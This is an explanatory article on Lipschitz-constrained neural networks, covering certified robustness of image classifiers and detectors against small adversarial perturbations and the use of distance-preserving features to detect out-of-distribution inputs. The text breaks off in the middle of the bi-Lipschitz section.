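# Lipschitz constraints, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection

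## What are Lipschitz constants, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs?

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the underlying inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by Rudolf Lipschitz. In machine learning, the function is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. Researchers constrain these networks to stop small hostile changes to an image from altering the network's answer, and to help the network flag images that are unlike anything in its training data. These two aims developed in separate fields, which use different terms and measures of performance.

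### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values. It is only a rough guide to how different two images look. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 in every value, which hardly anyone would see, moves the image by 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Changing one black pixel to white moves it by √3, or about 1.73.

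The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. Put differently, it is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3: the inputs 2 and 2.1 lie 0.1 apart, their outputs 6 and 6.3 lie 0.3 apart, and every other pair gives the same ratio. For a curved function the steepest slope decides. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks, is nearly flat over most of the number line, but its slope reaches 1/4 in the middle, so its constant is 1/4. (Some earlier work had put it at 1, an error that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct.) The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without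 limit.

A typical image network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights and then apply a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix's singular values determine how much it can stretch distances. In two dimensions, the matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has singular values 3 and 0.5. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the Lipschitz constant of the matrix multiplication. Since the ReLU never stretches distances, the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

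That product can be very large. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed an upper bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. The network's true constant may be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Computing the true constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so finding it exactly is impractical for large networks.

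A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, but not how much it can shrink it. For example, the function that keeps the first of two coordinates and drops the second has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never pushes two points further apart, yet it sends (5, 0) and (5, 100) to the same output. Luo and colleagues give the general case, in which a matrix with more columns than rows can have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and still erase every difference between inputs along some directions.

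### Class scores and softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a number for each class, called the class score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers turn the scores into something like probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these values, here 67%, is the softmax confidence. Because the exponential grows quickly, tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 raises the confidence to 95% without changing the order of the classes.

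A classifier's softmax confidence is not the chance that its answer is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In symbols, it is an input x + δ where the size of δ is at most some small ε and the classifier's answer differs from its answer on x. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term and constructed such an input for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

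The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). People cannot tell the two pictures apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the alteration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by moving each input value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

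Goodfellow and colleagues explain that tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because there are many of them. A single unit might multiply each input value by a weight and sum the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, then over n values the sum shifts by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, each value contributes only 0.00007, but the total shift is 10.5. This is also the largest shift the Lipschitz inequality allows. The image has moved a Euclidean distance of about 2.7, the unit's Lipschitz constant (the length of its weight vector) is about 3.9, and their product is 10.5. The shift reaches this limit because the attacker has moved the image in the direction that changes the unit's output most.

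Random changes rarely point in such a direction. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were barely readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. The classifier has no score for "car" and usually none for "something else". Softmax makes the animals' scores sum to 1 whatever the picture contains, so the classifier will wrongly label the car as a horse, a dog or some other animal.

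Zhang and colleagues report finding no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they propose that nearly all the probability of the new distribution must fall in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers, they apply this definition by label, so an image is OOD when its true class is not among the training classes. By this convention, a blurred photograph of a dog is in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, however unusual the blur.

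Adversarial examples and OOD inputs therefore call for different behaviour. A good classifier should still call the altered panda a panda, because it is one, but should decline to classify the car, or at least warn that its choice is worthless. An adversarial example is also by definition very close to an ordinary input, whereas an OOD input need not be close to anything in the training set. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work that combines the two subjects, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) observe that most research has treated them separately. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may also make tiny changes to the picture of the car to get it past a detector meant to flag it.

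### Accuracy under perturbation

Researchers measure how well a classifier withstands adversarial examples by its robust accuracy. For a chosen distance ε, Brau and colleagues define this as the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and gives the same label under every perturbation of size ε or less. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten test images right, but a change of size 0.5 or less can flip its answer on three of those eight. Its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy at distance 0.5 is 50%. At distance zero the two measures are equal. A robust accuracy figure means almost nothing without the distance and the way that distance is measured.

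Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate robust accuracy from both sides. They can run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. An attack may miss some, so accuracy under attack can be too high but never too low. Researchers can also prove a certified radius for each image, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. The proven radius is often smaller than the true one, so certified accuracy can be too low but never too high, provided the proof and the program that computes it are sound. The true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers, as *LiST* sets out.

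### AUROC

An OOD detector gives every input a detection score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, and the detector flags an input as OOD if its confidence is below the threshold. Every threshold trades off missed OOD inputs against false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots correct detections against false alarms for all possible thresholds. For confidence-based scores, *Combine and Conquer* (2024) states that this area is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

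With few inputs, one can calculate it by hand. Suppose three in-distribution images have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images have confidences of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. Pairing each in-distribution image with each OOD image gives nine pairs.

| In-distribution score | Higher than 0.85? | Higher than 0.55? | Higher than 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | no | yes | yes |
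| 0.60 | no | yes | yes |

The in-distribution image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half.) A threshold of 0.70 would catch two of the three OOD images, with one false alarm. Raising it to 0.90 would catch all three, with two false alarms. Some authors reverse the score, so that a high value means "unfamiliar". Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that this leaves AUROC unchanged if one also swaps the roles of the two groups.

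AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was still a decent detector of it, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. But a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 90% of OOD inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, only about one alarm in 112 will be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

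AUROC also depends on the test inputs being correctly labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on a document benchmark, much worse than guessing. The class labeled unfamiliar had been in the training data, so treating it as familiar lowered the detector's score.

### Near and far OOD

Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, so they are much harder to detect than far OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count images from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in a hundred other classes, as near OOD. Their far OOD group includes handwritten digits, house numbers photographed from the street (a collection known as SVHN), close-ups of textures, and scenery. According to the original *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD images differ from the training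 images in what they depict, while far OOD images also differ visibly in style.

ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that hardly any photograph is remote from all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore group its out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect, not by how close they are in meaning to ImageNet's classes. So for ImageNet, the claim that near OOD is harder to detect is partly true by construction.

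The gap between near and far OOD scores varies in recent results. One method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), trained on CIFAR-10, reaches an AUROC of 0.917 on CIFAR-100 and 0.970 on the house numbers. It reaches only 0.919 on the scenery, which is classed as far OOD but is barely easier for this method than CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.842 on NINCO, a hand-picked near OOD collection, and 0.967 on textures. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the OOD collection, as is a robust accuracy without its distance.

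### Two ways to distort a distance

Despite these differences, one can describe both failures as a network distorting distances. With an adversarial example, the network stretches the small distance between two images, so its outputs for them are far apart. With an undetected OOD input, the network may shrink the distance between very different images, such as a car and a horse, until they have nearly the same internal vector. This is called feature collapse, and later layers can't recover the lost difference. The description suggests that a network that roughly preserved distances would avoid both failures. However, a small Lipschitz constant only prevents stretching, so the network could still shrink distances by any amount. The following sections test the idea against proofs and experiments.

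## How does a small Lipschitz constant protect a classifier against small perturbations?

A classifier changes its answer only when another class's score overtakes the highest one, so an attacker has to close the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. If the network has a small Lipschitz constant, a small change to the image moves the scores only slightly, so closing the margin takes a larger change. The margin and the constant together give a certified radius, the size below which no perturbation can change the answer.

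### From margin to certified radius

Suppose a network gives its top class a score of 2.0 and the runner-up 0.9, so the margin M is 1.1. The shortest way to make these scores equal, in Euclidean distance, is to lower the first by 0.55 and raise the second by 0.55. This moves the list of scores by √(0.55² + 0.55²), or about 0.78. Any other class starts further behind and needs a longer move. For a general margin M, the scores have to move by at least

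√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

A perturbation δ moves the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change while L‖δ‖ is smaller than M/√2, and the certified radius is

r = M / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 1.1, the radius is 0.78 if L = 1 but only 0.016 if L = 50. Changing a single colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about four of its 255 steps moves the image a distance of 0.016.

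The calculation takes little computation because a single pass of the image through the network gives the scores. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate guarantees a stable prediction, not a correct one, so if the network misclassifies an image, it will also misclassify every image nearby. Certified accuracy therefore excludes images that the network misclassifies.

The certified radius depends on the margin relative to L, so multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2, which would certify a radius of 7.2 if its constant were 1. But the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. The other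 network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. Its margin is only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

The certified radius equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the scores change at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches. For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, changes at this rate. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2022) shows that, among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance to the best boundary gives the largest certificates. For real images, the best boundary is unknown, so nobody can write this function down.

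### Why the product of layer constants is too large

A certificate is valid only if the value used for L is not too low. Since the exact constant of a large network is impractical to compute, the usual substitute is the product of the constants of its layers. Luo and colleagues give the short proof. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then for any inputs u and v

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖u − v‖.

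Repeating the step for each further layer gives the product over the whole chain.

The product bound can be loose even for two layers. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3, each layer has constant 3 and the product bound is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. For a chain of ten such pairs, the true constant is about 58 and the product bound is about 3.5 billion. If L is AlexNet's bound of roughly 790,000, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009, about 1/400 of the smallest possible change in one colour value.

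An ordinary network's true Lipschitz constant is large, as the ResNet-56 example shows, so a better estimate would still not give a useful guarantee. Researchers instead build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. The product of these constants is then also at most 1, so they can use L = 1 in the formula without further calculation.

### Constraining the layers

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the result has Lipschitz constant 1. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for networks that generate images. They estimate the singular value by power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the length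 of the matrix times this vector. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5, and a starting vector halfway between the directions it stretches by 3 and by 0.5, the estimate is 2.15 at first and 2.999 after one round.

Dividing this matrix by 3 leaves singular values of 1 and 0.17. The layer no longer stretches anything, but it shrinks differences in the second direction to a sixth of their size. Ten such layers would shrink them by a factor of about 60 million. Training gradients pass back through the same matrices, so they shrink too. To avoid this, many researchers use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance. The product bound is then much tighter, because no layer stretches or shrinks one direction more than another.

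Adding a penalty to the training loss can make a matrix W nearly orthogonal. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalise the squared size of WᵀW − I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero exactly when all singular values of W are 1. But training also has to reduce classification error, so it brings W close to orthogonality without guaranteeing it, as Brau and colleagues note.

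Other methods build the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix, and a fixed formula converts it into an orthogonal one before the network uses it. The Björck iteration, for example, repeatedly replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The Cayley transform computes an orthogonal matrix in one step as (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where Aᵀ = −A. For most of these constructions, developers can compute the final weights once after training and store them, so the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

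Computing such a formula for every layer at every training step takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by optimising on the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices within the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step would move a matrix off this surface, so their optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points off it, then multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which is an infinite series, but the steps are small enough that they can usually keep only the first few terms. The resulting errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, a LipNeXt model's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

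Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are harder to constrain than plain matrices. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Only these shifts pass information between neighbouring positions before the final pooling, and removing them lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%.

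### Training for margin

If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny margins, its certificates are valid but too small to be useful, so the training loss must also reward large margins. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax confidence in the correct class. An unconstrained network can reduce it by scaling up all its scores, which increases the margin and the Lipschitz constant together and leaves the radius unchanged. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep doing this, because its margin on an image is at most √2 times the distance to the decision boundary. It can increase the margin only by moving the boundary away from the image or by making the scores change more steeply between the image and the boundary, up to the permitted rate.

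The hinge loss states the target directly. For a desired radius ε it is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and so is negative for a misclassified image. With ε = 0.5 and L = 1, the target margin is 0.71. An image with a margin of 0.34 adds 0.37 to the loss, and an image with a margin of 0.8 adds nothing.

Researchers can also keep cross-entropy and multiply the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Béthune and colleagues show that τ controls the balance between accuracy and certified radius. When τ is small, the loss is almost a straight line in the margin, so a gain on an image that is already safe counts about as much as a gain on a misclassified one. Training then maximises the average margin and may leave small groups of unusual images misclassified. In the extreme case, it can produce a classifier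 that gets nearly half its answers wrong even though the two classes never overlap. When τ is large, misclassified images dominate the loss, so accuracy rises and the certified radii shrink. Common software sets τ to 1 by default, which Béthune and colleagues partly blame for the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks.

Another design, GloRo, adds an artificial class meaning "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, so the network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when a real class has the highest score. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains the network for both accuracy and margin.

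### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best LipNeXt models outperform the earlier Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compare them with. The radii are Euclidean distances, measured with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
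| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The first three rows describe one network, while the last two describe separate networks trained for different radii. Training for the larger radius on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, and the network was still certifiably correct on fewer than a quarter of the test images.

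These radii are so small that the certificates guarantee protection against some invisible perturbations, but far from all of them. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one of its 255 steps moves the image by a distance of 0.22, which is more than the smallest radius in the table. Even 0.42 is less than the distance of 0.55 produced by a barely visible change of 0.01 in every value. The altered panda, a larger image, was about 2.7 from the original.

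The CIFAR-10 results also depend on extra training images, which for the network in the table were generated by a diffusion model. For a smaller LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters, adding such images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without them, increasing the model size from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but reduced certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so further gains soon require much more data.

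On ImageNet, the improvement is clearest at radius 1, where the earlier network LiResNet reached 14.2%. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt's 41.2% is only half a point above the result for BRONet, a network with 86 million parameters, although BRONet, unlike LipNeXt, used generated images.

According to Brau and colleagues, the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%. The network that reached it was trained on 300 million generated images by adversarial training, which perturbs inputs to raise the loss but does not prove that the network is robust. The same research predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for this network. Brau and colleagues do not say how large the perturbations were for the 74% or how they were measured, so subtracting LipNeXt's figures from it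 does not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

Like Lipschitz networks, randomised smoothing provides robustness guarantees. It takes a vote among a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. This works with any classifier, but the guarantees hold only with high probability and require thousands of passes through the classifier per image.

### Object detection

An object detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. Certifying its robustness is difficult because small changes to the picture can also move boxes or alter the final step that removes duplicates. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, therefore test whether Lipschitz constraints help in practice, without proving robustness. They replace nearly all the layers of SSD, a widely used detector, with 1-Lipschitz ones, but leave the part that computes each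 box's position unconstrained. They also train SLipSSD, a variant with rescaled layers and a larger Lipschitz constant.

They measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. It runs from 0 to 100, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one. They used six attacks on Pascal VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and on KITTI, which contains street scenes for autonomous driving. They used four on LARD, which shows runways from approaching aircraft. The table gives each detector's score under the attacks that lowered it most and least.

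| Test set and distance | Detector | Clean | Most harmful attack | Least harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 52.0 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 | 34.8 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
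| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 | 34.8 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

On KITTI and LARD, the constraint improved robustness with almost no loss of performance on clean images. On Pascal VOC, LipSSD lost 22 points of clean performance. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on such varied images. They also could not start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as SSD usually does, because those weights are not orthogonal. The distances are not directly comparable across datasets. A distance of 3 on the small Pascal VOC images, spread evenly over all the values of an image, is about ten times as much per value as a distance of 1 on the large KITTI images.

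The benefit does not seem tied to a particular attack, although scores under attack are only upper limits on the detectors' true robustness. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD on two of the attacks and then tested them on Pascal VOC at distance 5. SLipSSD did slightly worse on those two attacks (13.2 against 16.8, and 31.9 against 33.3) but better on the four not used in training. Under an attack that makes a detector mislabel objects, it scored 53.7 against SSD's 38.4. Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, but running it takes no longer.

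### What can a constrained network represent?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in 2018 that Lipschitz-based methods are limited in what they can represent, which might keep them from working on more complicated problems. For example, the absolute value function |x| never stretches distances, so a 1-Lipschitz network ought to be able to compute it. An ordinary ReLU network computes |x| by splitting x into x and −x, replacing the negative one with zero, and adding the two. But the splitting and the adding each have a spectral norm of √2, and dividing both by √2 to bring their norms down to 1 gives |x|/2. Adding layers does not help, since ReLU networks with this limit on each layer's norm cannot represent |x| at its full slope.

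In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a different activation function, GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting only rearranges the values, so none are lost. For example, sorting the pair x/√2 and −x/√2 gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, whose norm is 1, turns these into exactly |x|. They proved that GroupSort networks with suitable norm limits can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. However, Brau and colleagues caution that the proof limits the matrices by the largest change in any one coordinate, and that it does not immediately carry over to Euclidean distance.

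A 1-Lipschitz network with ReLUs can represent the absolute value function if it has residual layers. A residual layer adds its input to its output, so it needs only one ReLU: x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with many classes.

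### Does the constraint reduce accuracy?

Béthune and colleagues argue that the constraint itself does not make a classifier less accurate. Dividing all the scores of a trained network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes exactly the same predictions, because the order of the scores does not change. The constraint does limit how steep the scores can be, but they also prove that for essentially any division of the inputs into two classes, however intricate, some 1-Lipschitz function has exactly that decision boundary.

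In a practical test, a 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 images with random labels reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On CIFAR-10 with the true labels, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out images with an adjusted loss.

The rescaling argument shows what such networks can do in principle, but accuracy and certified radius still conflict. If L is 100, dividing the scores by 100 also divides the margins by 100, so the 1-Lipschitz copy is as easy to fool as the original. Béthune and colleagues varied the temperature and similar settings on CIFAR-10 and found that, once a network had reached the best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy, robust accuracy could rise only if clean accuracy fell. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt show the same tradeoff. The rescaling argument also fails for tasks where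 the size of the output matters, such as predicting the position of a box, so Lébé and colleagues left that part of their detector unconstrained.

### When a certificate is false

The proof of the certified radius assumes exact arithmetic and a true upper bound on L, but a real certifier uses rounded numbers and estimates. Power iteration is a particular risk because it approaches the largest singular value from below. In the earlier example, the first estimate was 2.15 when the true value was 3. Dividing the matrix by this estimate would give a layer with constant 1.4, but the certifier would still use 1 to calculate the radius. Small errors also compound across layers. If each estimate in a 32-layer network is 1% too low, the product of the layer constants can reach 1.38, making the claimed radius up to 38% larger than the proof supports.

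Tobler and colleagues found such failures when they wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program's correctness. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's group found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but adversarial examples within that distance turned up at an even higher rate.

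A method called Gram iteration avoids the underestimate by approaching the singular value from above. If it stops early, the certified radius is smaller than it could be, but still safe. Rounding can matter even for networks that need no such estimate. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate exponential to save time, so its constant is 1 only to the extent that this arithmetic keeps the matrices orthogonal.

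## Why should preserving distances help a network notice unfamiliar inputs?

To notice an unfamiliar input, a network has to avoid feature collapse in its feature extractor, the part that turns an input into the internal vector used by the last layer. A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent this collapse because it only limits how much the network stretches distances between inputs, so some researchers have also limited how much the network shrinks them.

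### Feature collapse

Suppose every input is a point with two coordinates. In the training data, the first coordinate is close to −1 for class A and close to 1 for class B, while the second lies between −1 and 1 for both. The first coordinate is enough to separate the classes, so a network can classify perfectly with the feature extractor

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

The point (1, 50) is about 49 away from the nearest training point. Its feature is 1, the same as for the ordinary class B point (1, 0), so the network assigns it to class B with the same confidence. This is a simple case of feature collapse, and it happens even though the extractor's Lipschitz constant is only 1.

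*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) explains that classifiers can learn to discard much of their input because the training task does not require it. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) adds that training stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct classes grow. The network then responds strongly to changes in those directions and hardly at all to changes in others.

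An ordinary last layer can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs even without feature collapse. Suppose class B's score exceeds class A's by 4x₁. The softmax confidence is 98% at (1, 0) and above 99.99% at (3, 0), although no training point lies near (3, 0). The feature value x₁ = 3 differs from every training value, but the confidence depends only on its distance from the decision boundary. A detector therefore needs features that preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a score that depends on that difference.

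### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call the desired property distance awareness, which means that a model's uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. Formally, the uncertainty must be

u(x) = v(d(x)),

where d(x) is the average squared distance from x to the training inputs and v is a monotonic function.

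They justify this goal with a worst-case argument. The training data contain no information about the correct labels of OOD inputs, so the cautious choice is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error across all possible labels. One measure of error is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). With ten classes, a uniform prediction of 10% each has the lowest worst-case score. It scores 0.90 whichever class is correct, while a prediction of 90% for one class, with the rest shared equally, scores 0.01 if that class is correct but 1.79 if it is not.

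For an input that may or may not be in-distribution, the best prediction for a class is

p_in · p_model + (1 − p_in) · 1/K,

where p_in is the probability that the input is in-distribution, p_model is the trained model's probability for the class and K is the number of classes. If the model gives "dog" 90% but p_in is only 0.3, the best prediction for "dog" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. However, their proof takes p_in as given and shows only that the best prediction depends on it. Their conclusion also requires the assumption that a model should estimate p_in from distance. The argument further assumes that every OOD input belongs to one of the K classes, which is not true of a car shown to an animal classifier. In their 2022 paper, they add that the uniform prediction can be too cautious.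 If a classifier with a truck class is shown a pickup truck, "truck" is a sensible answer.

The formal definition is also flawed because it can count an empty region as more familiar than the training data. If half the training points lie at −5 on a line and half at 5, the empty midpoint has an average squared distance of 25 from them, while a training point at 5 has an average of 50. The 2022 definition averages plain distances, which gives 5 in both cases and so still doesn't separate the midpoint from the training points. In practice, the methods described below depend mainly on how close an input's features are to the nearest training features or class centres.

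### The bi-Lipschitz condition

For distances between features to reflect distances between inputs, Liu and colleagues require the feature extractor h to be bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are positive numbers L₁ and L₂ for which

L₁ · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The right-hand side is the Lipschitz condition from the previous sections. The left-hand side limits shrinking, so two inputs that lie far apart cannot have nearly the same features. The extractor that keeps only the first coordinate fails this side, because the only value of L₁ that would work is zero.

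Detection needs the upper limit as well. Without it, small differences between ordinary images could scatter their features so widely that a detector would raise false alarms. Suppose every familiar test input lies within a distance r of some training input, while an OOD input is at least D away from all of them. The familiar inputs' features then lie within L₂r of a training feature, and the OOD input's features lie at least L₁D away from every training feature. The two groups are certain to be separate if L₁D is greater than L₂r, or

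D / r > L₂ / L₁.

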